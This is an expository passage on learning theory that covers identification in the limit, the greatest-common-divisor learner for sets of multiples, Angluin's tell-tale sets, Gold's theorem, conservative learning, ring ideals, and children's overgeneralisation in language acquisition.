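An enumeration learner can identify only finitely many of the sets of multiples, however they are listed, but a learner that calculates greatest common divisors can identify them all. After each example, it calculates the greatest common divisor g of the examples so far and guesses L_g, the set of multiples of g. In *Learning and mathematical theorems*, Yamamoto traces this learner on the examples 72, 48, 60 and 12, for which it guesses L₇₂, L₂₄, L₁₂ and L₁₂.

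The learner needs only its previous guess, 24, and the new example, 60, because the greatest common divisor of 24 and 60 is also that of 72, 48 and 60. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly replacing the larger of two numbers with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. Dividing 60 by 24 leaves 12, and dividing 24 by 12 leaves no remainder, so the greatest common divisor is 12.

### Why the divisor learner succeeds

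Suppose the target is L_k. Every example is a multiple of k, so k divides g, and L_g lies inside L_k. The guess is therefore never too broad.

Once k itself appears, g must divide k. Since k also divides g, the two are equal from then on, and the learner has identified the target. It often does so before k appears. For example, 18 and 60 are enough to identify L₆.

The first example also limits how often the learner can change its guess. If that example is x, the first guess is L_x. Each change replaces g with a smaller divisor of g, which is at most half as large, and g never falls below k. After n changes, k is therefore at most x/2ⁿ, which means that

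n ≤ log₂(x/k).

In Yamamoto's sequence, x is 72 and k is 12, so x/k is 6 and the learner can change its guess at most twice. It does change its guess twice. If the target is L₁ and the examples are 1024, 512, 256 and so on down to 1, the learner makes ten changes, which is also the most the bound allows.

Since k is at least 1, the learner will make at most log₂ x changes after the first example, x, and this limit can be computed without knowing k. No limit can be set before the first example, because the teacher can start with an arbitrarily large multiple of k. There is also no limit on how many examples the learner may see before its last change, because the teacher can repeat examples.

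L_g is the narrowest hypothesis consistent with the data. If any L_d is consistent, then d divides g, so L_d contains L_g. The divisor learner finds L_g by calculation, whereas the enumeration learner chooses from the same hypotheses by taking the first consistent one in its list.

### Tell-tale sets

The divisor learner relies on greatest common divisors, which have no counterpart in most classes. In 1980 Angluin found a condition that applies to any kind of class. A *tell-tale set* for a concept L is a finite set T of members of L such that no concept in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

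Once the data include all of T, a learner can safely guess L if L is consistent with the data. The target contains every example, so it contains T and can't be a proper subset of L. If the target is not L, it has a member outside L, which will eventually appear in the data and contradict the guess.

For the sets of multiples, {k} is a tell-tale set for L_k. If L_d contains k, then d divides k, so L_d contains every multiple of k and can't be a proper subset of L_k.

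A concept can have many tell-tale sets, and whether a set is one depends on the other concepts in the class. The set {12, 18} is another tell-tale set for L₆, because any d that divides both 12 and 18 also divides 6. The set {12} is not, because L₁₂ contains 12 and lies properly inside L₆. But {12} would be a tell-tale set for L₆ in a class that had only L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₆, since none of the other three lies inside L₆.

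### Angluin's theorem

Angluin's theorem concerns learners that are computer programs. It states that a program can identify a class from positive data if and only if the class has a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … with two properties:

- One program can decide, for any item and any position i, whether the item belongs to L_i.
- Another program, given any i, prints the members of a tell-tale set for L_i one by one.

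The second program prints finitely many items, but it need not stop or give any sign that it has printed the last one.

Shafer uses an idea from Lenore and Manuel Blum to prove that tell-tale sets are necessary. If a learner identifies L, some finite sequence of members of L must lock it, so that it never changes its guess afterwards as long as it sees only members of L. If no sequence did this, a teacher could show the first member of L, then some members that make the learner change its guess, then the second member, then more members that make it change again, and so on. This would be a complete presentation of L on which the learner never settled.

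The locked guess must be L, since the teacher could go on to show all of L. The items in the locking sequence also form a tell-tale set. If a narrower concept in the class contained all of them, the teacher could show the locking sequence and then the members of that concept. All of these belong to L, so the learner would wrongly keep guessing L.

The same argument explains why the second program can't always signal that it has finished. In Shafer's construction, the program searches for members of L that make the learner change its guess, and prints any it finds. Eventually none are left, but the program can't detect this, so it keeps searching.

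### Repairing the enumeration learner

Tell-tale sets are also sufficient, and the proof needs only one change to the enumeration learner. It still goes through the list in order, but it now guesses the first hypothesis that fits the data and whose tell-tale set has already appeared in the data. If S is the set of examples so far and T_i is the tell-tale set for L_i, the learner guesses

L_i, for the least i such that T_i ⊆ S ⊆ L_i.

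To see that this works, suppose the target first appears at position z. Its tell-tale set is a finite subset of the target, so the data eventually include the whole set, and from then on L_z always qualifies.

Each concept before L_z either lacks some member of the target or properly contains the target. If it lacks a member, the data eventually contradict it, as they would for the original enumeration learner. If it properly contains the target, then by definition its tell-tale set includes an item outside the target. That item will never appear in the data, so the hypothesis will never qualify. L_z therefore eventually becomes the first hypothesis that qualifies.

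The table compares three learners on the examples 18, 60 and 6. Both enumeration learners use the natural order L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and the repaired one uses {k} as the tell-tale set for L_k.

| Example | Original enumeration | Repaired enumeration | Divisor learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | L₁ | L₁₈ | L₁₈ |
| 60 | L₁ | None | L₆ |
| 6 | L₁ | L₆ | L₆ |

The repaired learner can't guess L₁ unless it sees the number 1. After 18, the only hypothesis whose tell-tale set has appeared is L₁₈. The example 60 contradicts L₁₈, and L₆₀ doesn't contain 18, so no hypothesis qualifies until 6 appears.

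The divisor learner is right one example earlier, and the gap could be much longer, since the teacher can delay showing 6 for any number of examples. A different tell-tale set wouldn't remove the problem, because no finite set covers all the pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6. With {2k, 3k}, for example, the repaired learner would guess L₆ after 12 and 18, but not after 18 and 60.

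The repaired learner identifies the whole class with any order of the list. This includes the natural order, where the original learner identifies only L₁.

Shafer's version of the learner allows for the limits of computation. After n examples, it considers only the first n hypotheses, so that each search ends, and it requires the examples to include only the part of each tell-tale set that the program has printed in n steps. On the sequence in the table, the first restriction would delay the guess L₆ until the sixth example. Under the second, the learner may guess an overgeneral hypothesis before the program has printed all of its tell-tale set, and withdraw it when the program prints an item that is missing from the data. A conservative learner could not do this, because it changes its guess only when an example contradicts that guess.

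### Items that belong to few concepts

Tell-tale sets can be hard to find directly, but every concept in a class has one if each item belongs to only finitely many of the class's concepts. This condition, due to Angluin, is called *finite thickness*, and the multiples meet it.

In such a class, a tell-tale set for L can consist of any member x of L and, for each concept that contains x and lies properly inside L, one member of L that the concept lacks. This set is finite because only finitely many concepts contain x. For example, for L₁₂ and x = 24, the concepts that contain x are the sets of multiples of 24's eight divisors. Of these, only L₂₄ lies properly inside L₁₂. Since L₂₄ lacks 36, {24, 36} is a tell-tale set for L₁₂.

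Lange and colleagues describe a learner for these classes that guesses an intersection of consistent concepts and doesn't use tell-tale sets. At each step it searches a longer initial part of the list and intersects the consistent concepts there. Only finitely many concepts contain the first example, so the data eventually rule out all of those that lack a member of the target. The remaining concepts all include the whole target, and the target is one of them, so their intersection is the target. After 12 and 18, the consistent sets of multiples are L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₆, whose intersection is L₆, which is also the divisor learner's guess.

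The condition for an enumeration learner to succeed is that each concept contains only finitely many others, which is different from finite thickness. The multiples have finite thickness but fail the enumeration condition. The finite sets of numbers meet the enumeration condition but lack finite thickness, since the number 5, for example, belongs to infinitely many of them. A learner can identify either class, so neither condition is necessary for learning in general.

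Angluin studied string patterns, which consist of symbols written one after another, with some parts marked as repeatable. Whether the class is learnable depends on whether a repeatable part must appear at least once. If it must, a pattern never has more symbols than a string that fits it, so a given string belongs to only finitely many concepts and the class is learnable. If it can be left out, the string *a* fits infinitely many patterns, including *a* followed by any number of *b*s and *a* followed by any number of *bb*s. Angluin proved that no learner can identify this second class if the alphabet has at least two symbols.

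### Classes that no learner can identify

An enumeration learner can identify every set of positive whole numbers that omits exactly one number, whatever order it lists the sets in. If the set of all positive whole numbers is added to this class, no learner can identify every set in the class.

The full set has no tell-tale set, because any finite set T leaves out some number n. The set of all numbers except n contains T and is a proper subset of the full set. By Angluin's theorem, no program can identify the class.

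Charikar and colleagues give a direct argument, using all the integers instead of the positive ones. In the same argument for positive integers, the teacher shows them in increasing order but leaves out 5. At some step the learner must guess "all except 5", because otherwise it would fail on that target. The teacher then shows 5, chooses a number it hasn't yet shown, such as 90, and continues in increasing order, skipping 90, until the learner guesses "all except 90". The teacher then shows 90 and repeats the process with another number.

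If this continues forever, the examples include every number, so the target is the full set. But the learner has guessed something else infinitely many times, so it hasn't identified that set.

Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. If L is an infinite set in the class, every finite subset T of L is also a concept in the class. This concept contains all of T but is a proper subset of L, so T can't be a tell-tale set for L.

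Shafer gives a proof that constructs a presentation on which the learner fails. If the learner identifies L, it has a locking sequence for L, which is a finite sequence of members of L after which it guesses L and no further members of L change that guess. The teacher shows this sequence and then repeats its first item forever. The target is the finite set of items in the sequence, but the learner keeps guessing L because every item it sees is a member of L.

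The sets of strings that finite automata accept include every finite set of strings and the set of all strings. No learner can therefore identify that class, and the enumeration learner fails on it whatever the order of its list. The same is true of the languages that context-free grammars generate, a larger class that includes all of these sets.

Lange and colleagues show that even finite thickness can be lost when concepts are combined. Suppose a class consists of the set of all strings and every set containing exactly one string. Each string belongs to exactly two concepts, so the class has finite thickness and is learnable. If we add all finite unions of these concepts, the class contains every finite set and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem it is not learnable. It would still be learnable if we added only unions of at most k concepts, for any fixed k.

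By contrast, the class of sets of multiples remains learnable when extended to all finite unions of those sets, because each union has a finite tell-tale set. For example, the set of numbers divisible by 4 or by 6 has the tell-tale set {4, 6}, since any union in the class that contains 4 and 6 must contain all multiples of both.

### Arithmetic progressions

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the impossibility of identification with a class that looks very much like the multiples. It consists of all the infinite arithmetic progressions of integers. For a starting point a and a step b, the one-way progression is

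P_{a,b} = {a, a + b, a + 2b, …}.

The two-way progression Q_{a,b} also continues downwards, to a − b, a − 2b and so on. For example, Q_{0,6} is the set of all multiples of 6, including zero and the negative ones, and Q_{0,1} is the set of all integers.

Suppose some learner identifies every progression. The teacher first shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued for ever, the target would be P_{0,1}, so at some step the learner must guess P_{0,1}. The teacher then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped. The data now look like those for P_{−1,1}, so the learner must eventually guess P_{−1,1}. When it does, the teacher shows −2 and again continues upwards until the learner guesses P_{−2,1}.

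The numbers shown always form an unbroken interval that grows at both ends. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is Q_{0,1}. But the learner has guessed a one-way progression infinitely often, so it has not identified the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that more computing power wouldn't help, because the argument applies to any rule that turns examples into guesses.

Each half of the class is easy to learn on its own. For the two-way progressions, a learner can take the greatest common divisor of the differences between the examples as the step. For the one-way progressions, it can do the same and use the smallest example as the starting point. The full class is harder because the learner must also decide whether the target has a smallest member, and the examples seen so far always fit a progression that continues below them.

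### Overgeneralisation as the only obstacle

Shafer summarises Angluin's theorem as showing that essentially only overgeneralisation can make identification impossible. The data rule out every other kind of wrong hypothesis, and if every concept has a tell-tale set, the learner can avoid settling on a hypothesis that is too broad.

A learner can also fail by guessing too narrowly. In the proof with arithmetic progressions, the target is the set of all integers, and every guess the teacher forces is too narrow. The learner could have avoided these errors by settling on "all integers", but that guess would have been overgeneral if the target had been P_{−2,1}. When a concept has no tell-tale set, no finite amount of data makes it safe to settle on it, and a learner that never settles on it fails when it is the target.

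Learners that are programs face a further obstacle, because tell-tale sets can exist even when no program can print them. De Brecht, Kobayashi and colleagues note in *Families of Closed Sets and Inductive Inference from Positive Data* that the existence of tell-tale sets doesn't in general imply Angluin's full condition. So Shafer's summary is exactly right for learners with unlimited computing power, but needs this qualification for programs.

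### From multiples to ideals

In one branch of algebra, the conditions for learnability coincide with properties that mathematicians already knew for other reasons. A *ring* is a set whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the integers or the polynomials in x. An *ideal* is a subset of a ring that contains zero and is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. Each ideal of the integers consists of all the multiples of some integer m, including zero and the negative multiples. According to de Brecht and colleagues, Angluin used these ideals in 1980 as an example of finite thickness.

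Stephan and Ventsov (2001), in *Learning algebraic structures from text*, studied commutative rings, where ab always equals ba, with operations that a program can carry out. They showed that a learner can identify all the ideals of such a ring from positive data exactly when the ring is Noetherian, which means that it has no infinite sequence of ideals in which each one is properly inside the next.

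This result uses a slightly weaker criterion of success than identification in the limit. The learner must describe the right ideal from some step onwards, but it may keep switching between different descriptions of it.

A generalisation of the divisor learner shows why the Noetherian condition is enough. It guesses the smallest ideal containing all the examples so far, and this guess is never overgeneral. Whenever an example lies outside the guess, the new guess properly contains the old one. In a Noetherian ring this can happen only finitely many times, and when it stops, the guess contains the whole target.

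A ring that is not Noetherian has an infinite sequence of ideals, each strictly containing the one before. Their union is also an ideal, but any finite subset of it lies inside one of the ideals in the sequence. The union therefore has no tell-tale set, so no learner can identify all the ideals.

In *Learning Algebraic Structures from Text Using Semantical Knowledge*, Stephan and Ventsov (1998) found that one can construct a suitable learner for any Noetherian ring from its programs for addition and multiplication. They also found that in some Noetherian rings no learner can settle on a single description of each ideal, so the general result needs the weaker criterion.

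Yamamoto shows how the calculation works for polynomials. With one variable, Euclid's algorithm still finds a greatest common divisor, such as x + 1 for x³ + 2x² + x and x² + 3x + 2. With two or more variables, some ideals can't be generated by a single polynomial, so the learner instead calculates a *Gröbner basis*, a standard set of polynomials that generates the ideal. After the examples x⁴ and y³, it guesses the ideal they generate. The example x⁵ + y⁶ is already in that ideal, so the guess stays the same. When x² appears, the learner changes its guess to the ideal generated by x² and y³.

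The ideals of polynomials in x and y also show that a class can be learnable without having finite thickness. De Brecht and colleagues point out that x belongs to the ideal generated by x and y, the ideal generated by x and y², the ideal generated by x and y³, and so on. These ideals are all different, so x belongs to infinitely many of them.

Stephan and Ventsov also proved that a learner can keep its changes of guess within a limit fixed in advance exactly when the ring is Artinian, which means that no infinite sequence of ideals keeps shrinking. The integers are not Artinian, because L₁, L₂, L₄, L₈ and so on, with zero and the negative multiples added, are ideals that shrink forever. So no limit can be set on the divisor learner's changes before it sees its first example. Arithmetic modulo 12 is Artinian. A learner there that starts with the ideal {0} needs at most three changes, for example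 to the multiples of 6, then of 3, then of 1.

For polynomials with rational coefficients, Stephan and Ventsov measured the number of changes with infinite ordinals and found that the exact bound for n variables is ωⁿ. With one variable the bound is ω, which means the learner can set a finite limit on further changes after seeing some data. If the first non-zero example has degree 5, at most five more changes can follow, because each change lowers the degree of the greatest common divisor.

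With two variables, one example may not be enough to set a limit. If the first example is x, the teacher could continue with y¹⁰⁰, y⁹⁹, y⁹⁸ and so on, or could start from y¹⁰⁰⁰ instead. The bound ω² allows a learner to replace its limit with a new one, and to wait until it has seen some data before deciding how many times it may do this.

### Several guesses at once

Charikar and colleagues weaken the criterion of success in a different way, by allowing a learner a fixed number m of guesses at each step. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, its m guesses always include the target, and it need not identify which guess is correct.

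With two guesses, a learner can identify the class that consists of the full set and the sets that omit one number. It always uses one guess for the full set and takes the other from the enumeration learner for the sets that omit one number.

Charikar and colleagues prove that m guesses are enough exactly when one can divide the class into m parts, each of which a learner can identify with a single guess. Such a division is enough because the learner can run a separate method for each part and list all their guesses. So two guesses are also enough for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's arithmetic progressions, one for the one-way progressions and one for the two-way ones.

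The other direction uses layers of tell-tale sets. With two guesses, each concept L must have a finite part T such that every concept in the class that is narrower than L and contains T has its own tell-tale set. The learner's first guess may then be too broad, and the learner searches for its second among the narrower concepts that contain T. With m guesses, the condition repeats through m layers. Charikar and colleagues ask only whether a rule for making the guesses exists, not whether a program could carry it out.

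Two guesses are not enough if the class also includes the sets that omit two numbers. The teacher first shows numbers as if the target were the full set, until the learner lists that set. The teacher then holds back some number i until the learner lists "all except i". If the learner still lists the full set alongside "all except i", the teacher holds back a second number j until the learner lists "all except i and j".

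With only two guesses, the learner must now have dropped either the full set or "all except i". The teacher goes back to presenting the missing set, or the broader one if both are missing. It repeats this forever, and ends up presenting one of these sets in full while the learner leaves it out of its guesses infinitely often.

If the class consists of all the sets that omit at most m numbers, a learner needs exactly m + 1 guesses. If it contains every set that omits finitely many numbers, no fixed number of guesses is enough. Charikar and colleagues contrast learning from positive examples with ordinary classification from labelled examples, where a list of guesses doesn't make any more classes learnable because the learner can test its guesses on further examples and keep the best one. With only positive examples, if the target is "all except 7", no further example will show that "all numbers"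 is wrong, so the learner has to keep both guesses.

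## Avoiding an overgeneral guess and withdrawing one

A learner can avoid getting stuck on an overgeneral hypothesis by never guessing too broadly, or by sometimes dropping a guess that still fits every example. The first policy is safer, but some classes can be learned only with the second. Children learning a language also seem to make overgeneral guesses and later drop them.

### Conservative learners

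A *conservative* learner, as Angluin defined it in 1980, changes its guess only when an example contradicts the guess. Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992), in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, describe such a learner as making only "justified mind changes".

An enumeration learner is conservative whatever list it uses. When a new example fits its current guess, the learner keeps that guess, because the hypotheses earlier in the list remain ruled out and the guess is still the first consistent one.

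The divisor learner is also conservative, because it gives up L_g only when it sees an example that is not a multiple of g and so lies outside L_g. Zeugmann and Lange, in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages*, give another class that a conservative learner can identify and an enumeration learner can't. The class consists of the set of all non-empty strings of *a*s and, for each such string, the set containing only that string. The conservative learner guesses the set containing only the string it has seen, and changes to the full set when a different string appears.

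A conservative learner that identifies a class never makes an overgeneral guess when the target is in the class. To prove this, suppose the target is L and the learner at some step guesses G, which properly contains L. Every later example belongs to L, and therefore to G. No example contradicts G, so the learner never abandons it and fails to identify L.

A conservative learner that makes even one overgeneral guess therefore never identifies the target, however early the guess comes. So if a successful conservative learner guesses a concept L that fits the data, the examples so far must form a tell-tale set for L. Otherwise, some narrower concept in the class would also contain all the examples and could be the target, which would make L overgeneral.

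The enumeration learner that waits for tell-tale sets becomes conservative if it also keeps each guess for as long as that guess fits the data. This can't leave the learner stuck on a wrong guess, because an example will eventually contradict any wrong guess whose tell-tale set has appeared.

A program can follow this rule only if it can determine when it has a complete tell-tale set. Lange and colleagues report that conservative learning therefore requires the program that prints each tell-tale set to stop when it has finished. Identification in the limit does not require the program to stop. A learner with unlimited computing power does not have this difficulty and can be conservative on every class it can identify.

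### A class that requires withdrawing a guess

Conservative programs cannot identify some classes that other programs can. Zeugmann and colleagues credit this finding to Angluin's 1980 paper and to their own work of 1992. Lange and colleagues describe one such class, which a program can identify only by withdrawing guesses that nothing has contradicted. The class is based on the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem).

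Let program k be the kth program in a numbered list of all programs, and suppose it is run with k as its input. Let A_k be the set of strings that consist of k *a*s followed by zero or more *b*s. The class contains every A_k. If program k halts after s steps, the class also contains, for each n from 1 to s, the finite set of strings that consist of k *a*s followed by at most n *b*s. If program k never halts, the class contains no finite sets for that k.

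This class can be listed without knowing which programs halt, using an entry for every pair of numbers k and j. If program k halts after s steps and s is greater than j, the entry is the set with at most s − j *b*s. Otherwise it is A_k. Running program k for z + j steps shows whether the string with k *a*s and z *b*s belongs to the entry. The string is excluded only if the program halts after more than j but fewer than z + j steps.

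A computable learner can identify the class in the limit. The first example reveals k. After n examples, the learner has run program k for n steps, and it guesses A_k if the program is still running. Once the program halts, the learner can determine which finite sets the class contains, and it guesses the smallest concept that fits the data. If the program never halts, the learner keeps guessing A_k, which is correct.

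Suppose program 3 halts after five steps and the target contains only *aaa* and *aaab*. The teacher shows *aaa*, *aaab*, *aaa*, *aaab* and *aaa*. The learner guesses A₃ for the first four examples and changes to "at most one *b*" at the fifth. It withdraws A₃ because its calculation has finished, since the fifth example is a string it has already seen twice and doesn't contradict A₃.

No conservative program can identify this class. Suppose one could, and we show it the strings with k *a*s and no *b*, one *b*, two *b*s and so on. If this continued forever, the target would be A_k, so the learner must eventually guess A_k. So at some step, after the string with y *b*s, the learner's guess must contain all the strings shown and also the next one, with y + 1 *b*s. We can find such a step with y at least 1 by checking whether each guess contains these strings.

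If program k halted after y steps or more, the set with at most y *b*s would be in the class and could be the target. The learner's guess would then be overgeneral, but a conservative learner that succeeds never makes an overgeneral guess. So program k either halts in fewer than y steps or never halts, and running it for y steps would show which. Since this method would work for every k, it would solve the halting problem, so no such learner exists.

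Each string in this example belongs to only finitely many concepts, so the class has finite thickness. Finite thickness is enough for identification in the limit but not for conservative learning. Lange and colleagues add that it is enough for conservative learning if a program can list all the concepts that contain any given item. For the multiples of k, a program can do this by finding the item's divisors. For *aaab*, a complete list would show whether program 3 halts.

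Each concept in the class also contains only finitely many others, so there is a list that puts narrower concepts first. An enumeration learner using this list would identify every target. But no program can use the list, because if one could check membership in the listed concepts, the enumeration learner would be a conservative program that identifies the class, and no such program exists.

### Guessing concepts that cannot be the target

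The hypotheses available to a conservative learner can matter as much as the class it has to learn. Lange and colleagues show this with a variation on the same example. If program k halts after s steps, sets with a gap now replace the finite sets in the class. Each contains the strings with at most m *b*s and those with more than s *b*s.

No program can learn this class conservatively as a *proper learner*, one whose guesses must be concepts of the class. The argument is nearly the same. After the strings with up to y *b*s, any guess from the class that fits them and also contains the next string is too broad for the concept whose gap starts at that string. Such a guess is safe only if program k never halts or has halted by step y, so the learner's guesses would again solve the halting problem.

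A learner that may guess other sets can avoid this by first guessing F_k, the set of strings with k *a*s and z *b*s for which program k is still running after z steps. If the program never halts, F_k is the same set as A_k, and the guess is correct. If it halts after s steps, F_k is finite. All the possible targets are infinite, so F_k can't contain any of them, and the learner will eventually see an example outside F_k, with s or more *b*s. By running program k for as many steps as that example has *b*s, the learner finds s. It can then guess the concept with the longest gap that fits the data.

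Ordinary identification in the limit doesn't depend on the hypotheses in this way. If a program can identify a class, it can do so with any list of the class's concepts that lets it check membership. Lange and colleagues prove that every class that a conservative learner can identify is part of a larger class that a conservative learner can identify using only the larger class's concepts as hypotheses. They suggest that when a class can't be learned with its own concepts, the problem "may be posed too specifically".

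### The Subset Principle

In research on language acquisition, the best-known form of this caution is the Subset Principle, which Berwick proposed in 1985 and Manzini and Wexler developed. Under this principle, a learner should guess the smallest language that fits the sentences it has heard. If the true language is larger, a later sentence will fall outside the guess and reveal the error.

Lange and colleagues remark that this is "easier said than done". There may be no smallest language that fits the examples. Suppose each concept in a class consists of 0 and all the numbers from some n upwards. After the example 0, every concept fits, and for each one there is a narrower one. A learner can still identify the class by waiting for a second number, but until then it has no smallest concept to guess. In the class based on the halting problem, the smallest set that fits *aaa* and *aaab* depends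 on whether program 3 halts.

Zeugmann and Lange discuss several ways to make "smallest" precise. The strictest requires every new guess to contain the previous one, as when the divisor learner moves from L₇₂ to L₂₄ to L₁₂. A weaker version requires a new guess only to keep every member of the target that an earlier guess included. The weakest requires a new guess to contain the old one only while the old one still fits the data. Learners that follow the weakest version can identify exactly the same classes as conservative learners, and each stricter version reduces what can be learned.

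The stricter versions rule out a conservative learner that identifies the class of sets omitting one number. This learner guesses that the omitted number is the smallest it has not yet seen. If the target is "all except 7" and the first example is 1, its guess changes from "all except 1" to "all except 2". The new guess leaves out 2, which the earlier guess correctly included, so the learner breaks both stricter rules.

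Fodor and Sakas argued in 2005 that, given other standard assumptions, a learner can't follow the Subset Principle if it adjusts its grammar after each sentence and doesn't store the sentences themselves. Psycholinguists commonly assume that children learn this way. When a new sentence contradicts its guess, such a learner should choose the smallest language that fits everything it has heard. But it remembers only the new sentence, and the smallest language that fits that sentence may lack much of what it had already learned.

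The problem arises even in a class of three concepts: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. After the example 1, the learner guesses {1, 2}. If the next example is 3, the smallest concept that fits is {1, 3}. But if the learner hears 2 before 3, only {1, 2, 3} fits. A learner that remembers only its guess can't distinguish these cases, because its guess before hearing 3 is {1, 2} in both. If it moves to {1, 3}, its concept may be too small, and 2 may never come up again. If it moves to {1, 2, 3}, it may stay overgeneral forever.

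The divisor learner also remembers only its previous guess, but it avoids this problem because that guess contains everything it needs from earlier examples. Whether the Subset Principle requires a memory for examples therefore depends on how much information about them the guesses contain. Fodor and Sakas considered ways to reconcile the principle with learners that remember only their previous guess, and found serious drawbacks in all of them.

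### Children who guess too broadly

If children followed the Subset Principle, they would not build grammars that allow more than adult English does. Yet they say things that suggest such grammars, such as Shafer's examples *Don't giggle me*, *Don't say me that* and *Auntie is a good cooker*. Children rarely hear adults say these things, so they probably come up with them on their own, and they eventually stop despite getting little correction.

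These errors could be slips that the child's grammar never allowed. Even so, a child can't avoid the risk of overgeneralising by generalising as little as possible. Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, describes the task as a paradox: to speak like an adult, a child must use verbs in structures it has never heard them in, but avoid the ones that adults reject. English speakers add *un-* to many verbs to describe reversing an action, as in *untie*. A child who added it only to verbs already heard with it would never make a mistake, but would not have learned the rule. Children who do extend the rule produce forms such as *unhate* and *unsqueeze*.

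Researchers have proposed two main explanations of how children stop overgeneralising, both based on what the children hear. On the *entrenchment* account, the more often a child hears *giggle* in any construction without hearing *giggle the baby*, the worse *giggle the baby* sounds. On the *preemption* account, the effect comes from hearing another way to express the same meaning, such as *make the baby giggle*.

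*Preemption versus entrenchment* (2015) compared the two. The participants were 72 children aged about five to six and a half, 72 aged nine to ten and a half, and 72 adults aged 18 to 22. They rated sentences such as *Daddy giggled the baby* on a five-point scale. Entrenchment predicts lower ratings for verbs that are more frequent overall, and the ratings supported this. Preemption predicts lower ratings for verbs that are more frequent in the closest alternative (here, *Daddy made the baby giggle*), but the ratings did not support this.

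This study used judgement tasks, which researchers generally consider unsuitable for children younger than five or six. It therefore shows which errors sound worse to children who can already judge sentences, but not how younger children first begin to give the errors up. Brooks and colleagues had found a related pattern in 1999, with children more willing to accept *vanish* with an object, as in *vanish the rabbit*, than to accept the more common verb *disappear* with one.

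The evidence on preemption is mixed. Ambridge, Pine and colleagues reviewed studies of word meanings, word forms and verbs in *The retreat from overgeneralization in child language acquisition*, and found support for preemption and two other proposals. Other experiments suggest that both the meanings of verbs and their frequency play a part.

Suppose a child assumes that every meaning has only one form. Then hearing *make the baby giggle* contradicts any grammar that uses *giggle the baby* for that meaning, and even a conservative learner would drop that grammar. In effect, the assumption removes from the class every language that allows both forms, so the child's first guess was wrong but not overgeneral. But English allows both *roll the ball* and *make the ball roll*, so a child who applied the assumption strictly would reject correct English. Under entrenchment, by contrast, no sentence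 contradicts the broad grammar. The child withdraws it because some forms occur often and others don't occur, which a conservative learner can't do.

### What Gold's theorem does not show about children

Some philosophers and linguists have used Gold's theorem to argue that much of our knowledge of language must be innate. They reason that because children learn their language with almost no negative examples, they must start with an innately restricted set of possible languages.

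Johnson objects that this argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's theorem, it means identifiable in the limit. What we know about children concerns a different sense, in which a class is learnable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires the language or something close enough to it between the ages of one and five. Neither kind of learnability implies the other.

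Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. That limit doesn't matter in practice, because the truths a calculator can't compute don't come up in normal use. Similarly, the sequences of sentences that make every learner fail may never occur in a real childhood. The theorem is also not about innateness, so even if children do need restrictions, it can't show where they come from.

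But Johnson also defends the theorem against critics who think it applies only to unrealistic learners. The philosopher Fiona Cowie objected that children don't test every logically possible grammar, and the psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected that Gold's learner had no biases. Johnson suspects they confused the theorem with the enumeration learner, which Gold used only to prove that some classes can be learned. The theorem covers every learner, whatever its biases or memory limits.

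Cowie suggested that general preferences, such as "Prefer more general hypotheses", would be enough to make natural languages learnable. Johnson replies that a learner with this preference is still subject to the theorem. The learner would also do badly on classes that other learners can identify, such as the multiples of k.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence against their grammar. Johnson replies that such a learner can recover from a grammar that is too broad. For example, it could switch to a smaller language if the next thousand sentences it heard included none of the larger one's extra sentences. But no such rule lets it identify a class that Gold's theorem excludes, because every rule fails on some target and some sequence of sentences.

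Johnson's point about abnormal sequences doesn't help a conservative learner, though. The proof that it can't recover from an overgeneral guess applies to each sequence separately, so it holds for everyday speech as well as for orderings no child would hear.

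## What negative examples change

A negative example can contradict an overgeneral guess, which no positive example can do. As Gold proved, the enumeration learner therefore identifies every class that can be listed, whatever the order of the list, if its labelled data eventually include every item.

### Why any order works with labelled data

Suppose the target first appears at position z in the enumeration. Each earlier hypothesis differs from the target on at least one item. If that item belongs only to the target, the learner eventually sees it as a positive example that the hypothesis excludes. If it belongs only to the hypothesis, the learner eventually sees it as a negative example that the hypothesis includes. Either example contradicts the hypothesis, so the data eventually rule out all z − 1 earlier hypotheses and the learner settles on the target.

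With the multiples in natural order and the target L₆, three examples are enough.

| Example | Hypotheses before L₆ that it newly rules out | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 6, a member | L₄, L₅ | L₁ |
| 2, a non-member | L₁, L₂ | L₃ |
| 3, a non-member | L₃ | L₆ |

Labels also help with classes that no learner can identify from positive data alone. One such class contains the set of all numbers and every set that omits exactly one number. If a learner is told that 7 is not a member, the only set in the class that fits is the one that omits 7.

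The teacher can still delay the useful examples for as long as it likes. If the labelled examples are instead independent random draws, and every item has some chance of appearing, the learner's chance of error falls quickly. For each hypothesis before the target, choose one item that contradicts it, and let p be the smallest probability among the chosen items. After n draws, the chance that the learner is still wrong is at most

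(z − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that every countable class is identifiable at an exponential rate of this kind, and that the rate is optimal.

### How many negative examples are enough

Most of the labels in a full sequence are unnecessary. A non-member x rules out L_d when d divides x. If the target is L₁₂, the non-members 4 and 6 are enough to rule out every overgeneral hypothesis: 4 rules out L₁, L₂ and L₄, and 6 rules out L₃ and L₆. The positive example 12 rules out every hypothesis that lacks 12. One negative example would not be enough, because it would have to be a multiple of both 4 and 6 to rule out L₄ and L₆, and any such number is a multiple of 12 and so a member.

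The same reasoning works for any k. Every overgeneral hypothesis contains L_{k/p} for some prime p that divides k, so the non-members k/p, one for each such prime, rule out all of these hypotheses. No single non-member can rule out both L_{k/p} and L_{k/q} for different primes p and q, because any common multiple of k/p and k/q is a multiple of k. In the natural order, the learner therefore needs exactly as many negative examples as k has different prime factors. For k up to a million, that is at most seven, because the product of the first eight primes is 9,699,690.

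### Asking whether a guess is too broad

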